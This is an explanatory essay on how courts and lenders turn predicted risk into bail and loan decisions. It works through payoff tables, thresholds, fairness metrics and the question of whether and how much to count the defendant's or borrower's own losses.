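# Counting the Subject's Utility in Risk-Based Decisions: Defendants, Borrowers and the Institutions That Score Them

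## How a predicted risk becomes a decision

Risk-based decision-making means choosing how to treat a person according to the estimated probability that they will do a particular thing. Judges in many American courts see a score for a defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again before they choose between jail and release. Lenders check an applicant's credit score before they approve a loan. Employers, universities and insurers use predictions in similar ways.

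Economists and computer scientists usually describe such a choice with a model from decision theory. The decision-maker, an institution such as a court or a bank, lists how much each possible result would benefit or harm it, weights each result by its probability, and picks the action with the best average. The subject is the person whose risk is predicted and who is affected by the decision. The model usually leaves out the effects on the subject, such as what months in jail do to a defendant or what a refusal does to a borrower's plans. That benefit or harm, measured against a stated baseline, is the subject's utility. Adding it to the model changes some decisions, and people disagree about how to measure it and how much weight to give it.

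### Two cases: bail and lending

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail, at home, or at home under conditions such as supervision. The law still presumes the defendant innocent. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk score, often from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the official page from APPR, which helps courts use the tool, the PSA estimates how likely a defendant is, if released, to fail to appear in court, to be arrested for a new crime, and to be arrested for a new violent crime. It uses nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court attendance, and its point system is public. The decision affects the defendant's liberty first, but it also affects potential crime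 victims and the taxpayers who pay for jails and supervision.

APPR lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users of the PSA, along with many counties and cities. In New Mexico, the PSA had reached 12 of the 13 judicial districts by December 2025 (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg 2025, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*). New Jersey Courts counted 54,633 assessments in 2024, up from 48,147 in 2022.

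In lending, a bank decides whether to make a loan, and often at what interest rate and up to what limit. CFPB's *What is a credit score?*, a consumer guide from the US financial regulator, describes the score as a prediction of credit behavior, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time. More specifically, according to Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) in *Credit Scores*, scoring models predict whether a person will be 90 or more days late on a payment, on any debt, within the next eight quarters. The decision affects the applicant, who gets or loses the use of the money, and the bank, which earns interest or takes a loss. FICO and VantageScore are the most common scores. For mortgages, FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, an April 2026 announcement from the federal housing regulator, added VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. The rollout is slower than the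 announcement suggests. According to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* page, lenders outside the program still use the older Classic FICO, and FICO 10T has no date yet.

In both cases the predicted event stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. Arrest records miss some crimes and include some people who committed none. A borrower who falls 90 days behind on a credit card may still repay the car loan.

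### Prediction and decision

A prediction assigns a probability to something unknown, while a decision is an action. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue that writers on algorithmic fairness often conflate the two, and that only the action can be fair or unfair, because a prediction affects no one until somebody acts on it. Their example is COMPAS, a model that scores the risk of reoffending. In their view, it creates racial discrimination only once judges base decisions on its scores.

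Courts use PSA scores for different decisions. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the scores set the intensity of monitoring after release, from no reporting at all to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit, but judges do not use them to choose between detention and release (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026, *Evidence to Move Forward*). In New Jersey, courts combine the scores with the current charges to produce recommendations on release, but the judge may decide otherwise. *Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025) examined 330 cases in one New Jersey courtroom and found that departures from the recommendation were common. Most defendants ended up in detention or under the strictest monitoring, including defendants whom the tool rated as lower risk. One courtroom is a small sample, but it is enough to show that you cannot infer the decision from the score alone.

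Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore separate two roles. The prediction-modeler builds the model and tries to make it accurate, and its accuracy can be checked against what people later did. The decision-maker tries to achieve a goal, such as profit or public safety. Decisions can't be checked in the same way, because whether one was right depends on the goal. Different departments or companies often hold the two roles. FICO, for instance, lets lenders define a good score, and APPR states that the PSA itself does not recommend release or detention. Local officials have to write the policy for that decision.

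One could instead build the decision-maker's priorities into the model, by training it to treat one kind of mistake as worse than another and then applying a 50 percent cutoff to its output. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that in theory this gives the same decisions as setting the cutoff to fit the priorities, as long as the training weights match the real costs. In practice, training also penalizes complexity, which pulls predictions toward the middle. People with quite different risks can then get nearly the same score, and no later cutoff can separate them. Under conditions Gans specifies, which some common weighting schemes may not meet, it is better to learn plain probabilities and apply the priorities afterward. A court or bank can then change its priorities without retraining the model. This advice is weaker when the people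 using the probabilities cannot work out the best rule for themselves. A judge who weighs a score from 1 to 6 alongside the facts of the case and two lawyers' arguments may be in this position.

### The payoff table and the threshold

A payoff table holds one value for each combination of decision and outcome. Take a bank that lends one dollar at interest rate z and loses the whole dollar if the borrower defaults. Its table, in dollars, looks like this:

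| | Borrower would repay | Borrower would default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lend | +z | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The bank does not know whether a borrower will repay, only the probability p of repayment. The expected utility of lending is the average of the two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities: p × z − (1 − p) per dollar lent, where z is the interest rate. At 10 percent interest, the bank gains an average of 4.5 cents per dollar lent to a borrower with a 95 percent chance of repaying, and loses an average of 6.5 cents per dollar lent to a borrower with an 85 percent chance.

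The same reasoning works for any choice between acting and not acting. Let q be the probability of the event in question. Let G be what the decision-maker gains by acting, compared with not acting, if the event happens. Let L be what it loses by acting, compared with not acting, if the event does not happen. With both quantities positive, acting has the higher expected utility when

q × G > (1 − q) × L,

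which rearranges to

q > L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the probability at which the decision-maker does equally well either way. The threshold is the probability at which the decision changes. A decision-maker that considers only its own expected utility sets its threshold at its break-even point. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula in terms of all four payoffs. The subject also has a payoff table, usually with a different break-even point, and a threshold can take account of both. Only differences within a column matter, so adding the same amount to both entries in a column does not change the threshold.

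For the bank, the event is repayment and the action is lending, so G is z and L is 1. The bank lends when

p > 1 / (1 + z).

At 10 percent interest this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. One default wipes out the interest on ten good loans, so the bank needs at least ten borrowers in every eleven to repay. Scantamburlo and colleagues use a more general version in which the bank may lose only part of the loan and could invest the money elsewhere. If the alternative investment earns 3 percent, the break-even point rises to about 0.94. If instead the bank recovers half of a bad loan, it falls to about 0.83. At 25 percent interest, with total loss on default, it is 0.80.

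For bail, let H be the harm of the crime that a released defendant might commit, and C the cost that the court assigns to detention:

| | Defendant would commit a crime if released | Defendant would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detain | −C | −C |
| Release | −H | 0 |

Detention costs C whatever the defendant would have done. Release costs q × H on average, where q is now the probability of a crime. The court therefore detains when

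q × H > C, or q > C / H.

The general formula gives the same answer, with G equal to H − C and L equal to C. If the court counts the crime as ten times as bad as the detention, it detains anyone with more than a 10 percent risk. If it counts the crime as twice as bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If it counts the detention as worse than the crime, it detains nobody. A fuller table would include the harm of a missed court date.

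The entries in the bank's table are its own money, but in the court's table the harm H falls on a victim and at least part of C falls on taxpayers. The court's "utility of the decision-maker" is therefore its estimate of what matters to other people. Whoever fills in the table decides whether C also includes the defendant's loss of liberty or only the price of a jail bed.

A false positive is the mistake of acting when the predicted event would not have happened, and a false negative is the mistake of not acting when it would have. In bail, a false positive is detaining someone who would have committed no crime. In lending, if the predicted event is repayment, a false positive is lending to someone who defaults, and a false negative is refusing someone who would have repaid. Writers who predict default instead swap the two labels, so it helps to check which event a paper counts as positive.

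### What a good score leaves open

The formulas require a probability, but the scores in use mostly supply a ranking. Albanesi and Vamossy stress that this is all credit scores provide. In their data from the credit bureau Experian for 2004 to 2015, the default rate was 22 percent among borrowers scored as "near prime", 44 percent among "subprime" borrowers and 68 percent among "deep subprime" borrowers. Risks varied widely within those bands, and for 41 percent of consumers the band did not match their actual default probability. A bank has to work out what default probability a given score implies for its own loans.

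PSA scores also have to be converted to probabilities using local data. Among New Jersey defendants on pretrial release from 2021 to 2023, between 11 and 13 percent of those with the lowest score for new criminal activity were charged with a new offense, compared with 58 to 66 percent of those with the highest, according to New Jersey Courts. In the felony cases that Severson and colleagues analyzed from two New Mexico districts, the corresponding rates were about 8 percent and 40 percent. The populations and counting methods differ, so the gap does not show that either state's figures are wrong. But a court with a detention threshold of 50 percent would detain the highest-scoring group if it used New Jersey's rates and release the same group if it used New Mexico's.

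These rates also describe groups. Lovins and Magnuson warn that the PSA does not give the probability that a particular person will miss court or be arrested again. In Multnomah County, if you pick at random one person who missed court and one who did not, the one who missed court has the higher score about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Even if someone fixed all this and produced a perfectly calibrated score, the threshold would still be open because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the best decision would still depend on the payoffs. A score is calibrated when its probabilities match what happens, so that 20 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 20 percent go on to do what was predicted. A calibrated 20 percent is a reason to detain if H is six times C and to release if H is four times C.

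A 50 percent cutoff maximizes the number of correct classifications, which is the right goal only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Choosing it because it looks neutral is therefore still a choice about how to weigh those mistakes. If a bank charged 10 percent interest and lent to everyone with a better than even chance of repaying, it would lose, on average, 34 cents per dollar lent to borrowers with a 60 percent chance. Under the simple assumptions above, a 50 percent cutoff would make sense only if the interest rate were 100 percent.

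New Jersey's figures on violence make the court's side of this concrete. The PSA puts a flag on defendants with an elevated risk of violence, and of the flagged defendants on release, between 16 and 20 percent picked up a new violent charge. Suppose a court detained everyone with a flag, and take charges as a stand-in for crimes. It would jail four or five people who would have faced no such charge for each one who would have. By the formula, that policy makes sense only if a violent offense is at least five or six times as bad as a detention. Better data could sharpen the 16 to 20 percent, but it could not show whether five or six is the right ratio. That is a value judgment. (Multnomah County took a different course and left the flag out of the report that its judges see, because courts elsewhere had found it unreliable.)

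Moving the threshold can also change how a rule treats different groups. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that a decision rule that is fair at one threshold may not be fair at another, so a bank may change the fairness of its lending by adjusting its interest rate, even if its model stays the same.

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, treat even the measurement of the decision-maker's own utility as a value-laden choice. They argue that large organizations pursue several goals at once, and that one cannot simply infer the weight given to each goal from their behavior. This problem seems more serious for courts than for banks. A bank can take the interest rate and its past losses from its accounts, and argue about the rest. A court has no accounts that measure a week of detention and a robbery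 in the same units, so somebody has to decide how much weight one gets relative to the other. Any detention policy implies such a ratio, even if nobody in the court has written it down.

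## Find what a model of the institution's interests leaves out

A court's decisions could be unfair to defendants even if its predictions were accurate and it had stated how bad it thinks a crime is compared with a detention. Their fairness also depends on which harms the court counts. The court may leave out the defendant's loss, or count it but assume that detention is equally bad for everyone. Or it may rank defendants by risk when the riskiest defendants are also the ones whom jail harms most. Better predictions would not fix these problems, because none of them is a mistake about what the defendant will do.

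### The subject's loss is missing

Gupta and colleagues' threshold formula allows payoffs to vary from person to person, but it includes only the decision-maker's payoffs, not the subject's loss.

Figures from Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, give a sense of how much this can matter. For a borderline defendant, one whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient judge would release, detention adds about 14 days behind bars and costs taxpayers about $288. Yang cites an estimate that each new arrest before the case ends costs society about $44,700. With C at $288 and H at $44,700, the court gains by detaining anyone with more than a 0.6 percent chance of a new arrest, which is nearly everybody. But Yang also estimates that the detained defendant loses about $18,960 in earnings over a working life. Adding that loss to C raises the threshold to 43 percent, even though the forecast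 of the defendant's risk is unchanged.

This rough arithmetic leaves out missed court dates, the loss of liberty itself and any later crime that detention causes, and no real court jails everyone above 0.6 percent. Still, the defendant's loss here is more than sixty times the cost to the jail.

The same thing happens in lending. A bank that charges 10 percent interest refuses anyone with less than a 91 percent chance of repaying. Suppose that, per dollar borrowed, a loan is worth 20 cents to an applicant who repays and costs 30 cents to one who defaults. An applicant with an 88 percent chance of repaying would gain 14 cents on average, and the bank would lose about 3 cents. The bank refuses, although the applicant would gain more than four times what the bank would lose. If a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, the threshold should be 81 percent. (Whether the bank should bear the 3 cents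 is a separate question. A government could subsidize the loan instead.)

Counting the borrower's utility can also make a lender stricter. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, a borrower who defaults pays fees and penalties and may find it harder to get credit later. At 25 percent interest, a bank maximizing profit lends to anyone with more than an 80 percent chance of repaying. If the borrower gains 10 cents per dollar lent by repaying and loses 90 cents by defaulting, someone with an 85 percent chance of repaying loses 5 cents on average, while the bank earns about 6. Models of the delayed impact of lending start from the possibility that an approved loan can hurt the borrower.

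### The loss is the same for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, do include a cost of detention. In their model, Y is 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 for anyone else. X is what the court can observe about the defendant, and d(X) is the probability that the court detains. The court chooses the rule d that maximizes

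E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)],

where E means the average over all defendants. The first term counts the violent crimes that detention prevents and the second counts the detentions. The constant c is the cost of one detention measured in crimes, so it is the ratio C / H from the court's payoff table.

The expression can be rearranged to E[d(X) × (p − c)], where p is the defendant's probability of committing a violent crime. The best rule is therefore to detain when p is above c, as in the payoff table, with the same threshold for every race. If the court must also detain the same share of each race, or have the same false positive rate for each, the best rule will in practice need different thresholds for different races.

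Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested this on 3,377 black and white defendants with COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. They set a single threshold so that the court would detain 30 percent of defendants overall. Under that threshold, the court would detain 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants with no arrest for a violent crime in the following two years, the rates would be 32 percent and 14 percent. Closing these gaps has drawbacks, which the table shows. Every rule in the table still detains 30 percent of defendants, and "low risk" means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person.

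| Added requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

They don't recommend the single threshold, but they do say in its favor that it holds everyone to the same standard and avoids race-specific thresholds, which American courts would probably review under their strictest constitutional test.

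But the standard is the same only if detention costs everyone the same, and the model assumes it does. If two defendants each have a 25 percent risk and c is 0.2, the court detains both. One might be a man who lives alone and would keep his job, so that detaining him costs only 0.1, and the other a woman raising two children by herself, so that detaining her costs 0.4. A court that counted these actual costs would detain the man and release the woman.

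Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that the cost of detention, c, is the same for every defendant, and say that relaxing this assumption would not much affect their formal results. They are right about the algebra, since c becomes c(X) and the court detains when p exceeds it. But the threshold then differs from person to person, so two defendants with the same risk may be treated differently. The paper keeps c constant because individual costs are hard to estimate. For cases such as the sole caretaker of children, it suggests that the judge's discretion may be justified, provided that it does not introduce bias. The Broward data could not have supplied these individual costs anyway, since it covers race, age, sex, prior convictions and COMPAS scores, but not jobs or families.

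*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds another argument for a single threshold. When the costs and benefits of decisions fall mostly within a community, for example because defendants and crime victims live in the same neighborhoods, the threshold that is best for society as a whole is also best for each community. This is a good argument against race-specific thresholds, but it again assumes that costs and benefits are about equal for all individuals, and the paper lists variation between people as a complication.

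### Risk and harm rise together

If the costs of detention varied at random, a single threshold would get some individual cases wrong, but high-risk defendants would still be the best ones to detain on average. Yang's Example 4 shows what can happen when those costs rise with risk. It divides 100 hypothetical defendants into three groups. The benefit of detention is the flight and crime it prevents, and the cost includes the harm to the defendant.

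| Group | Number | Benefit of detention | Cost of detention | Net benefit | Best decision | Decision based on risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 10 | 100 | 115 | −15 | Release | Detain |
| Medium risk | 60 | 50 | 70 | −20 | Release | Detain |
| Low risk | 30 | 40 | 5 | +35 | Detain | Release |

A court that follows the risk tool gets every decision wrong. If the figures are amounts per defendant, the best rule produces a net benefit of 30 × 35 = 1,050, while the risk-based rule produces a net loss of 10 × 15 + 60 × 20 = 1,350. Detaining all 100 people would lose 300, and releasing them all would lose nothing. No cutoff on risk does better than releasing everyone, because any cutoff low enough to detain the low-risk group also detains the 70 people the court should release.

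Starting with the riskiest defendants is a mistake only if the cost of detention rises faster with risk than the benefit does. If detention cost 50 for everybody, the net benefits would be 50, 0 and −10, and starting with the riskiest would be correct.

Evidence on how common this pattern is in real courts is mixed. Yang and coauthors found that defendants charged with drug offenses were more likely than others to miss court or be arrested again. Detention also made these defendants more likely to plead guilty and less likely to have a formal job afterward, so they seem to be both high-risk and "high-harm". But Yang also reports evidence that detention appears to do more harm to people with short criminal records and to people who had jobs, who have more to lose. A short record usually means a lower risk score, so for these defendants high harm probably goes with low risk. Yang calls the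 evidence "far from definitive", and it does not show that Example 4 describes a typical courtroom. A court with only a risk score cannot tell whether it does, which is why Yang proposes a "net-benefit" tool that predicts harm as well as risk.

Following the "best decision" column would also be an uncomfortable policy, since it would mean jailing low-risk people because they would lose little by it. But Yang uses the example to criticize risk tools, and that criticism holds whether or not anyone would want to adopt the policy.

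### Whether fairness metrics repair the omission

A group fairness metric compares statistics between groups, such as whether their detention rates or error rates are equal. Researchers developed many of these metrics because they worried about how automated decisions affect disadvantaged people, so one might hope that the metrics account for the subject's interests.

Example 4 gives a reason for doubt. Suppose black and white defendants divide into the three risk groups in the same proportions, with the same benefits, costs and reoffending rates. A court that follows the risk tool detains 70 percent of each race and makes the same mistakes at the same rates. It passes every group fairness metric but detains exactly the people it should release. The metrics miss this because they compare one race with the other, and the court treats both equally badly.

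Enforcing a fairness metric can even do harm. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied a classifier trained under a limit on the statistical association between group membership and its scores. They measured each group's welfare as the share of its members who receive the favorable decision, and gradually tightened the limit. A small tightening may change no decisions but make the model fit the data worse. A larger one gives some people the favorable decision and takes it away from others, and the disadvantaged group is not guaranteed to gain. Hu and Chen prove that some tightenings leave both groups and the decision-maker worse off. In their analysis of Adult, a standard dataset of census records, the welfare of men and women went up and down as the limit changed.

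If a bank moves from approving 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another to approving 50 percent and 38 percent, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but both groups lose. A limit on the gap does not guarantee either group a minimum approval rate. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) make the general point in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that fairness constraints can equalize benefits but cannot express the total benefit.

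The result shows that stricter constraints can hurt everyone, but not how often they do in practice. Both groups can lose only if the total number of favorable decisions falls. In the Broward calculations, the court always detains 30 percent of defendants, so one race's detention rate can't rise unless the other's falls. Hu and Chen's welfare measure is also crude, since it counts every approval as an equal benefit, even a loan the borrower can't repay. According to *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), few researchers have studied fairness constraints on institutions that maximize profit, which is the case that matters for lending.

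### Equal usefulness to the decision-maker

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to how fairness metrics define equality. Most require equal treatment for people of equal "merit", where merit is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as repayment for a bank or reoffending for a court. Two people therefore count as equal when they are equally useful, or equally troublesome, to the institution. What the subject cares about, such as days spent in jail, is a separate variable that the definition leaves out.

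Their main example of a metric is predictive parity, which requires that the people selected from each group have the same average merit. Suppose an employer can predict merit perfectly and hires everyone who is worth the wage. If merit is yes-or-no, everyone hired from either group has it, so predictive parity holds automatically and the employer counts as fair by definition, however unequal the result.

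One of their examples goes further. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose that 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of another would be productive, and that hiring an applicant is profitable if their chance of being productive is above 50 percent. An employer who knows only each applicant's group hires everyone. This violates predictive parity, because the workers hired from the first group are more productive on average. If the employer instead has a perfect test, it hires only the productive applicants in each group, and predictive parity holds. The rule is now fairer by this metric, but 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second are no longer hired.

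Kasy and Abebe also object that the metrics cover only treatment within a single decision, so they can rule out treatment that would make up for existing inequality elsewhere. Their other objection is that the metrics compare groups, so they don't detect large inequalities within a group.

They also tried this on the COMPAS data, comparing the actual scores with two alternatives. One is an "affirmative action" version, which lowers every black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one. The other predicts reoffending perfectly. For each version they estimated how long defendants would spend in jail.

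| Scores | Reoffending among high scorers, black / white | Average days in jail, black / white | Racial gap in days | Spread of jail time across the middle half of defendants, in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative action | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 12 | 24 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 24 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 23 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves down the table, since the reoffending rates of black and white high scorers move closer together. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles at the first step. Kasy and Abebe say that inequality between the races grows at every step, but by their own figures the gap is about the same under perfect prediction as under the actual scores. The spread among defendants in general does grow at that step. The estimates also assume that among defendants with the same recorded features, such as age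 and prior offenses, differences in scores are as good as random, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

In a later review, *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) applies the argument to most fairness definitions in use and covers lending and bail with the same model. The review proves that equal error rates and similar criteria are close to holding when profits are close to their maximum. That maximum is the profit of a decision-maker who makes no mistakes, whose error rates are all zero and therefore equal. Courts are nowhere near that point, so the proof is compatible with the finding by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that the best rule for public safety produced very unequal false positive rates. In practice, the usual metrics do constrain an institution, sometimes severely, but Kasy's argument that they measure people by the institution's goals still stands.

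Kasy makes an exception for demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favorable decisions regardless of merit. That brings it closer to the subject's interests, but distributing loans equally does not distribute welfare equally if the loans help some people more than others.

Gupta and colleagues do not regard the metrics as flawed, because their framework yields the standard criteria under certain subject utilities. For instance, if everyone gains the same amount from an approval, whether or not they repay, equal approval rates mean equal average utility. This defense is reasonable, but whether a metric is adequate then depends on facts about the subjects that the metric leaves out. For bail, equal detention rates would mean equal average harm only if the average harm of a detention were the same in each group.

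Choosing rules by the standard metrics can also be wasteful. Using German credit data, Gupta and colleagues picked out the lending rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity (equal approval rates among applicants who would repay). Judged by the bank's profit and by how utility was distributed between groups of applicants, many of these rules did worse than rules chosen by those two criteria. Narayanan (2026) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

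### Accuracy as a judgment about whose benefit counts

Maximizing accuracy also builds values into the decision. It treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and, as Rosenfeld and Xu show, implies a judgment about whose benefit counts. Welfare economists often score a policy by averaging people's utilities, weighted by how much each person counts. Accuracy, the share of people for whom the prediction is right, is an average of this kind in which everyone has equal weight and gets a utility of 1 from a right prediction and 0 from a wrong one.

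Their example is a school that can offer extra help to some of the students who need to pass a graduation exam. The school trains a model on past students to predict whom the help will enable to pass, and maximizes the model's accuracy. Accuracy counts successes but does not reflect which students get the help or how much passing would change each student's life. A student who needs the diploma for a job counts the same as one who would be fine without it.

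Equal weights sound fair, but whether the subject benefits from an accurate prediction depends on the use. Patients generally benefit from a correct diagnosis. The same assumption makes little sense for bail, because a defendant who would commit a crime if released does not benefit when the court predicts this correctly and jails him. Counting accuracy as his welfare would mean treating his jailing as a gain to him, while counting it as the court's success leaves his welfare out.

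One can also work backward from decisions to how much weight they imply for each person's welfare. Hu and Chen prove that for any set of decisions a loss-minimizing model produces, there are weights under which a planner maximizing total welfare would have made the same decisions. Kasy and Abebe do a similar calculation for yes-or-no decisions, where a person is worth accepting if their weight times their gain exceeds the cost. Suppose each loan costs 1 unit to provide, and the lender approves an applicant who would gain 2 units but refuses one who would gain 10. These decisions maximize welfare only if the approved applicant's weight is at least 0.5 and the refused applicant's is at most 0.1, so a unit of benefit has to count at least five times as much when it goes to the approved applicant. The lender need not believe this, and probably just expects the approved applicant to repay. Kasy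 and Abebe treat such weights as one measure of how much social power different people have.

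## Decide whose interests count, and whether any may be discounted

An analyst has to decide whether a defendant's loss belongs in the payoff table before measuring it. Cost-benefit analysts call this the question of standing. A person has standing if the analysis counts their gains and losses. An analyst can also give standing to only some of a person's interests, for example by counting what a burglar suffers in prison but not what he gains from the burglary. Weight is a separate question, because the interests of a person with standing may be counted in full or at a discount. The argument over bail is mostly about the discount.

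### Gains from crime

The economist Gary Becker started the dispute in 1968 with a model that measures the social harm of a crime as the victim's loss minus the offender's gain. The model treats crime like pollution from a useful factory, as a harm partly offset by a benefit. Two years later, George Stigler asked what evidence there was that society values the utility someone gets from murder, rape or arson, as Miceli (2021) recounts in *Should Offenders’ Gains Be Counted?*. Lewin and Trumbull went further in 1990, arguing that people who call an act criminal have already judged that it has no social value.

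Counting a defendant's gain from crime raises the threshold for detention. Suppose a defendant might steal goods worth $1,000 to their owner and $400 to him, and detaining him costs $150 in total. If his gain does not count, the court should detain him when the risk of theft is above 15 percent. If it does count, the net harm is $600 and the threshold rises to 25 percent. For violent crimes the difference is probably small, since few people would value the attacker's gain at anywhere near the victim's loss.

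David Friedman defended Becker's approach, arguing that an analyst who first sorts people into the deserving and the undeserving has assumed the conclusion. Steven Shavell took a middle position, in which society gives little value to benefits that come from enjoying a victim's suffering but may count other benefits, such as a driver's benefit from arriving on time. Miceli worries that when a law is unjust, as in cases of civil disobedience, treating the gain from breaking it as worthless repeats the law's mistake.

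Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle disputes over standing from the value assumptions behind the method, and accepted that the method is useful only where people generally agree on those assumptions. Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, treated these disputes as questions about legal rights. In a later paper, *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty* (2024), Zerbe gives a thief's gain no standing because the thief has no right to the goods, except when the analysis is about whether theft should be illegal. But his account of American slavery shows how this approach can go wrong. Whether abolition passes a cost-benefit test can depend on whether the analyst counts what freedom was worth to the enslaved people. Counting it assumes the answer to the question at issue, so the analysis cannot determine by itself who has standing.

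Even a court that agrees with Stigler and ignores the gain from a crime can still count a detained defendant's lost liberty. Detention prevents people from doing lawful things, such as going to work or putting their children to bed, whereas the gain from a crime comes from doing something the law forbids. In the payoff table, that gain appears only where the court releases someone who then commits a crime. The loss of liberty appears wherever the court detains someone, including defendants who would have done nothing wrong.

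### The defendant's gain in an economic model of bail

Landes (1974), in *The Bail System*, gave defendants standing from the start by assuming that they are members of the community. In that model, the court chooses how many defendants to release so as to maximize

net benefit = defendants' gains + savings on jail − expected harm − cost of recapture and extra trials.

The harm from releasing defendants includes new crimes, flight and the intimidation of witnesses. The court should keep releasing people until the next defendant's gain no longer exceeds the expected harm plus court costs, minus the savings on jail. If releasing one more person would cause $900 of expected harm and $200 in court costs but save $300 on jail, the court should release that person if release is worth more than $800 to them.

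The defendant's gain includes earnings, the value of freedom and better prospects afterward, partly because people who are free are less likely to be convicted. This last gain raises Stigler's question again, because avoiding conviction spares an innocent defendant an injustice but lets a guilty one escape a penalty. Landes says in a footnote that anyone who thinks gains from further crimes are improper can discount them, and anyone who feels strongly that innocent people should not be in jail can give the defendants' gains extra weight.

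Landes then compares two ways to select defendants. The court can charge each defendant $800 for release, or offer each one $800 to stay in jail. If the value people put on freedom does not depend on their wealth, the same people go free either way. If they value freedom more when they are richer, more go free when the state has to pay. This is because the least someone would accept to give up a thing they own is usually more than the most they would pay to get it. Zerbe cites a finding that people wanted nineteen times as much to sell the right to a day's saltwater fishing as they would have paid to acquire it.

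Zerbe's rule is to value the loss of anything a person legally holds at the price they would accept for it. Because the law presumes defendants innocent, the rule suggests valuing their liberty at the amount they would accept to go to jail rather than the lower amount they would pay for release, which raises the threshold for detention. The choice also matters for poor defendants, who may be unable to pay much but could still demand a lot.

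Landes prefers paying defendants, partly because it respects the presumption of innocence: people go to jail only if they accept full compensation. But the most dangerous defendants might demand the most, so Landes suggests capping the payment and, if necessary, detaining them against their will. Compensation does not by itself lower the threshold, because the defendant's loss becomes a cost to taxpayers.

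American courts credit defendants' time in jail against any later sentence. Ferzan, in *The Trouble with Time Served*, objects that people whose cases end in acquittal or dismissal get nothing, and that the credit lets the state avoid the full cost of pretrial detention. The credit still matters for measuring a defendant's loss because, as Yang points out, jail before trial may only move the time forward for someone who would have gone to prison anyway. If so, a court that counts a smaller loss for this person is measuring the harm rather than discounting it.

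### The argument against a discount

Landes does not settle how much weight the defendant's gain should get. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, argue that American law already sets that weight. They take the law as a premise without endorsing it.

They start from the Supreme Court's position that detention before trial is permitted when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty. They read this as a cost-benefit test under which detention must at least prevent more harm than it inflicts. The courts also forbid punishment before conviction, so the state has to defend detention as regulation. In *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, their version for general readers in The Appeal, they stress that the government does not claim that the detainee deserves to be detained.

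A judge who counts a day of the defendant's suffering as half as important as equal suffering by a crime victim needs a reason. The obvious one is that the defendant is probably guilty, but relying on it would treat the defendant worse for a crime that nobody has proved, which looks like punishment. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that the court must count harm to the detainee in full.

To see what is at stake, split the cost of detention in the court's payoff table into J, the cost to taxpayers, and D, the defendant's loss. Let w be the weight on D, so that w = 1 means no discount. With H still the harm of the crime, the court detains when

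q > (J + w × D) / H.

Yang's figures for a borderline defendant, with lost earnings as D, give these thresholds:

| Weight on the defendant's loss | Risk above which the court detains |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 2.4 | Nobody |

D includes more than lost earnings. Stevenson and Mayson surveyed people about the harm of being in jail, and respondents rated it so high that, unless we discount it, almost no defendant is dangerous enough to detain.

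They suspect that courts detain many more people than this because judges and the public discount defendants' wellbeing. Some possible motives, such as race and class bias, are easy to reject. Accused people are disproportionately Black, brown and poor, while the public tends to imagine the typical victim as white and wealthy.

### Whether an accusation weakens the claim

The reason for discounting a defendant's welfare that Stevenson and Mayson find hardest to dismiss is that some defendants created the danger themselves. Suppose a man is charged with threatening to kill his former partner, and his messages to her are in the file. If one of them must bear a month of misery, it seems wrong to give his the same weight as hers. Stevenson and Mayson say that in some circumstances it seems unjust not to discount the arrestee's welfare relative to that of the person he is credibly alleged to have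 threatened.

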